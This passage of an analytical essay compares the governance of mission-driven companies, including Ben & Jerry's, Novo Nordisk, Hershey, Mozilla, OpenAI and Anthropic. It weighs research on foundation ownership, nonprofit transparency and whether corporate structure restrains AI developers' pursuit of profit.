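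Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that also counted past service. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors appointed by the owner. The board was designed to appoint its own members, but Magnum said it would choose a new independent chair, who would then choose the other directors.

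The fight continued through 2026. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, accused Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum said Ben & Jerry's remained a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had depended on about $5 million a year from the company, warned that its operations were at risk. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

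On 21 August a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*) but let claims about payments and governance continue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Cohen said afterwards that the dispute was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Magnum, Mittal's opponent in the dispute, accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

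Fried and Reiter call people like these directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors but answer to nobody, and argue that such people may harm both the investors and the mission. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.) *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, takes nearly the opposite view, that the danger is a parent company that nobody can restrain and whose motives differ from its subsidiary's.

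Both readings fit the events. The board had enough power to start a dispute with its owner, but the owner controlled the assets that decided the result. OpenAI's structure is stronger in this respect, because the Foundation appoints the people who run the business and must approve bylaw changes that disproportionately harm its special shares. OpenAI's safety committee is more like the ice cream board, because it relies on the business it is supposed to restrain.

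The table sets the four organisations beside OpenAI.

| Organisation | Who appoints the company's board | Overlap between the boards | What is public | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | The Foundation, as owner | Separate chairs since 2025 | The charity's tax returns; audited accounts for the whole group | California's attorney general; the IRS |
| Novo Nordisk | Mainly the Foundation, through its votes; employees elect some directors | The Foundation's chair also became the company's chair in 2025 | The Foundation's articles, annual reports and answers to the governance code; the company's stock-market filings | The Danish Business Authority |
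| Hershey | The trust, through its votes | A few people | The company's stock-market filings | Pennsylvania's attorney general and courts |
| Ben & Jerry's | Until 2026, mostly the independent directors themselves | Two owner-appointed directors out of 11 | The terms of the 2000 merger; parts of a confidential settlement, through court filings | A court, if the directors or the owner sue |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, through its Class N stock | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors | The charity's tax returns; both certificates; the 2025 agreements; little about internal rules | The attorneys general of California and Delaware; the IRS |

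### What research on foundation ownership has found

Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School found that foundation-owned firms in Denmark perform strongly, as Eldar and Ørberg note. Companies like Novo Nordisk have long puzzled economists because a foundation has no owners who get richer when its company does well, so its board might be expected to tolerate lazy managers.

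In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 to find out why some do better than others. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation was from its company's management. A foundation scored higher if its board shared few members with the company's board. Companies with greater managerial distance tended to perform better financially.

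This finding bears most directly on OpenAI's overlapping boards, but it is a correlation. Distance may help because a foundation's directors can judge managers more easily from outside. Or success may produce the distance, because successful companies grow, sell shares to the public and recruit separate boards. The study measured profit, so it doesn't show whether distance would make a company safer.

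*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often say that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

That gap is too large to credit to ownership alone. Founders usually give a company to a foundation only after it has become valuable, so companies that fail early are rarely foundation-owned. Suppose that half of all companies that reach the age of 20 also reach 40, whoever owns them. If founders gave companies to foundations only at age 20, half of the foundation-owned companies would reach 40, compared with a much smaller share of all companies ever started, even though ownership had no effect on survival. A fair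 comparison has to match foundation-owned companies with others of the same age, size and industry.

Eldar and Ørberg suggest another reason for caution. Many European foundations own businesses, such as Rolex, Ikea and Novo Nordisk, whose strong brands or patents provide a steady income even in bad years. These companies might have done well under any competent owner. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors is in a very different position, so Danish survival rates are weak evidence of how it would fare.

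### Whether openness helps a nonprofit

Erica Harris, Christine Petrovits and Michelle Yetman found a similar pattern among American charities in a 2015 article in *The Accounting Review*. They grouped Form 990 answers from 10,846 organisations between 2008 and 2010 into seven aspects of governance. Charities with good practices, such as written policies, independent audits and accessible financial information, tended to receive more in donations and government grants.

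Harris and Daniel Neely later studied charities that had earned a transparency seal from GuideStar, a database of nonprofits, by supplying information about themselves. The following year, these charities received 53% more in contributions than charities without the seal. They already tended to have better governance, stronger performance and more professional staff.

That last finding makes the 53% hard to interpret. A charity with a good fundraising department will probably fill in its GuideStar profile and write better appeals to donors. The seal may bring in some money, but the department's other work could explain much of the difference. Researchers would learn more if they could assign seals at random, or compare the same charity before and after it earned one while nothing else changed.

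Margaret Szper and Aseem Prakash came closer to the second approach in 2011, when they followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State whose ratings from a charity watchdog changed. The changes generally didn't affect donors' support. The sample was small and came from one state, and a rating isn't the same as disclosure, but the result suggests that donors may not react much to new information about governance.

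The reward may not apply to OpenAI, because donations to its nonprofit had nearly stopped by 2022 and donors who cared about open bylaws had almost nothing left to withhold. Investors did have money to withhold, but they can ask for documents privately before they invest. OpenAI could therefore stop offering its documents to the public without risking its funding.

### The claim that structure makes little difference

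In the AI Now Institute's report of November 2026, Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, was sceptical of all such arrangements. She compared the conduct of Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with that of Anthropic and OpenAI under its successive structures. All three say their AI should benefit humanity, but she found that each settled conflicts in favour of its financial interests.

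She attributes this mainly to the cost of AI. Companies have to keep raising money to train and run their models, and investors expect a return. Lévesque cites Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The design has two strengths. Google is a rough baseline because it has no special structure to protect its mission, and OpenAI's changes allow a comparison of the same company at different times. But unlike the others, Google also has an enormously profitable advertising business and doesn't need a new funding round to survive. If Google and Anthropic behave alike, it would be unclear whether Anthropic's trust does nothing or does just enough to offset the greater pressure Anthropic faces from investors.

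OpenAI's history also makes it hard to tell whether structure changes conduct. The company became more commercial as its structure changed, but in the same years it released ChatGPT, gained powerful rivals and began to need far more computing power. The new structures may have been as much a result of commercial pressure as a cause of commercial behaviour.

There is still good evidence for Lévesque's view. Fried and Reiter, citing The Wall Street Journal, report that Anthropic relaxed a safety policy in February 2026. It had paused work on models that it might classify as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better model. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* says OpenAI has been a "Microsoft satellite" since Microsoft first invested in 2019, although Microsoft had no power to appoint the nonprofit's board.

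The best evidence that structure mattered is OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep nonprofit control. The two attorneys general who pressed for this had a say only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Fried and Reiter, who favor more protection for investors against mission guardians, agree that starting as a charity made it hard for OpenAI to reduce the guardians' power.

Still, the officials preserved a power that may go unused. The safety committee's two delays are the strongest evidence that the structure has affected OpenAI's products, but an ordinary company with a cautious safety team might have made the same decisions.

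Altman's dismissal in 2023 is evidence both for and against the view that structure changes conduct. Directors who answered to investors would hardly have risked the whole company over a loss of trust in its chief executive. Fried and Reiter quote one director as saying that destroying OpenAI "could be consistent with the board's mission". The structure allowed the board to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the dismissal last.

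*Artificial Intelligence*, part of the Harvard Law Review's survey of developments in the law, argues that AI companies designed their structures to resist stockholders, when the greater threat to their missions may come from other groups. At OpenAI, those groups included employees who held equity and a partner that supplied the computing power. On this view, the structure failed because it guarded against the wrong people, and a better one might work. For example, a board could pay safety staff in a way that doesn't depend on the share price, or keep a second supplier of computing power ready.

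Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is harder to fit into Lévesque's conclusion. The company risked losing government business by refusing to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It put a principle ahead of revenue, at least in the short run, but it isn't clear that the trust influenced the decision. Anthropic's founders might have made the same choice without the trust, and a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff.

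Three companies are too few to show whether structure changes conduct, even if every judgment about them is correct. Suppose that an ordinary company chooses profit in 90% of serious conflicts, and that a mission structure reduces this to 70%. That would be a large benefit when the conflicts concern dangerous technology. But if a researcher compared one conflict at an ordinary company with one at each of two mission-driven companies, all three would choose profit about 44% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the researcher would see no difference between them.

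Studying more decisions from each company would help only to a limited extent, because the same few leaders make most of them. Outsiders also see an unrepresentative selection. They may hear about a model released against staff advice, because it can become a scandal, but they don't hear about a product that a director quietly talked managers out of. The most useful evidence would be a record of each company's conflicts over safety, including who objected, what the company would have given up by heeding the objection and what it did, but none of the three publishes one.

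Lévesque's evidence supports the narrower claim that structure alone doesn't force a company to keep its promises, but three cases are too few to support her broader claim that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure. Fried and Reiter argue from the other direction and have the same problem. They use two companies, one of them an ice cream company, to generalise about fully independent guardians.

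In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of her report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give outsiders new ways to apply pressure, including shareholder activism and securities law. Shareholder activism will be hard to use, because the voting rules at Anthropic and OpenAI would keep activists from replacing the board, though they could embarrass it with a proposal at an annual meeting.

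Securities law looks more useful. A listed company that tells investors how its board oversees dangerous models can be liable if the description is materially false, and the regulator can act without owning any shares. The company could still change its oversight, as long as it described the change accurately.
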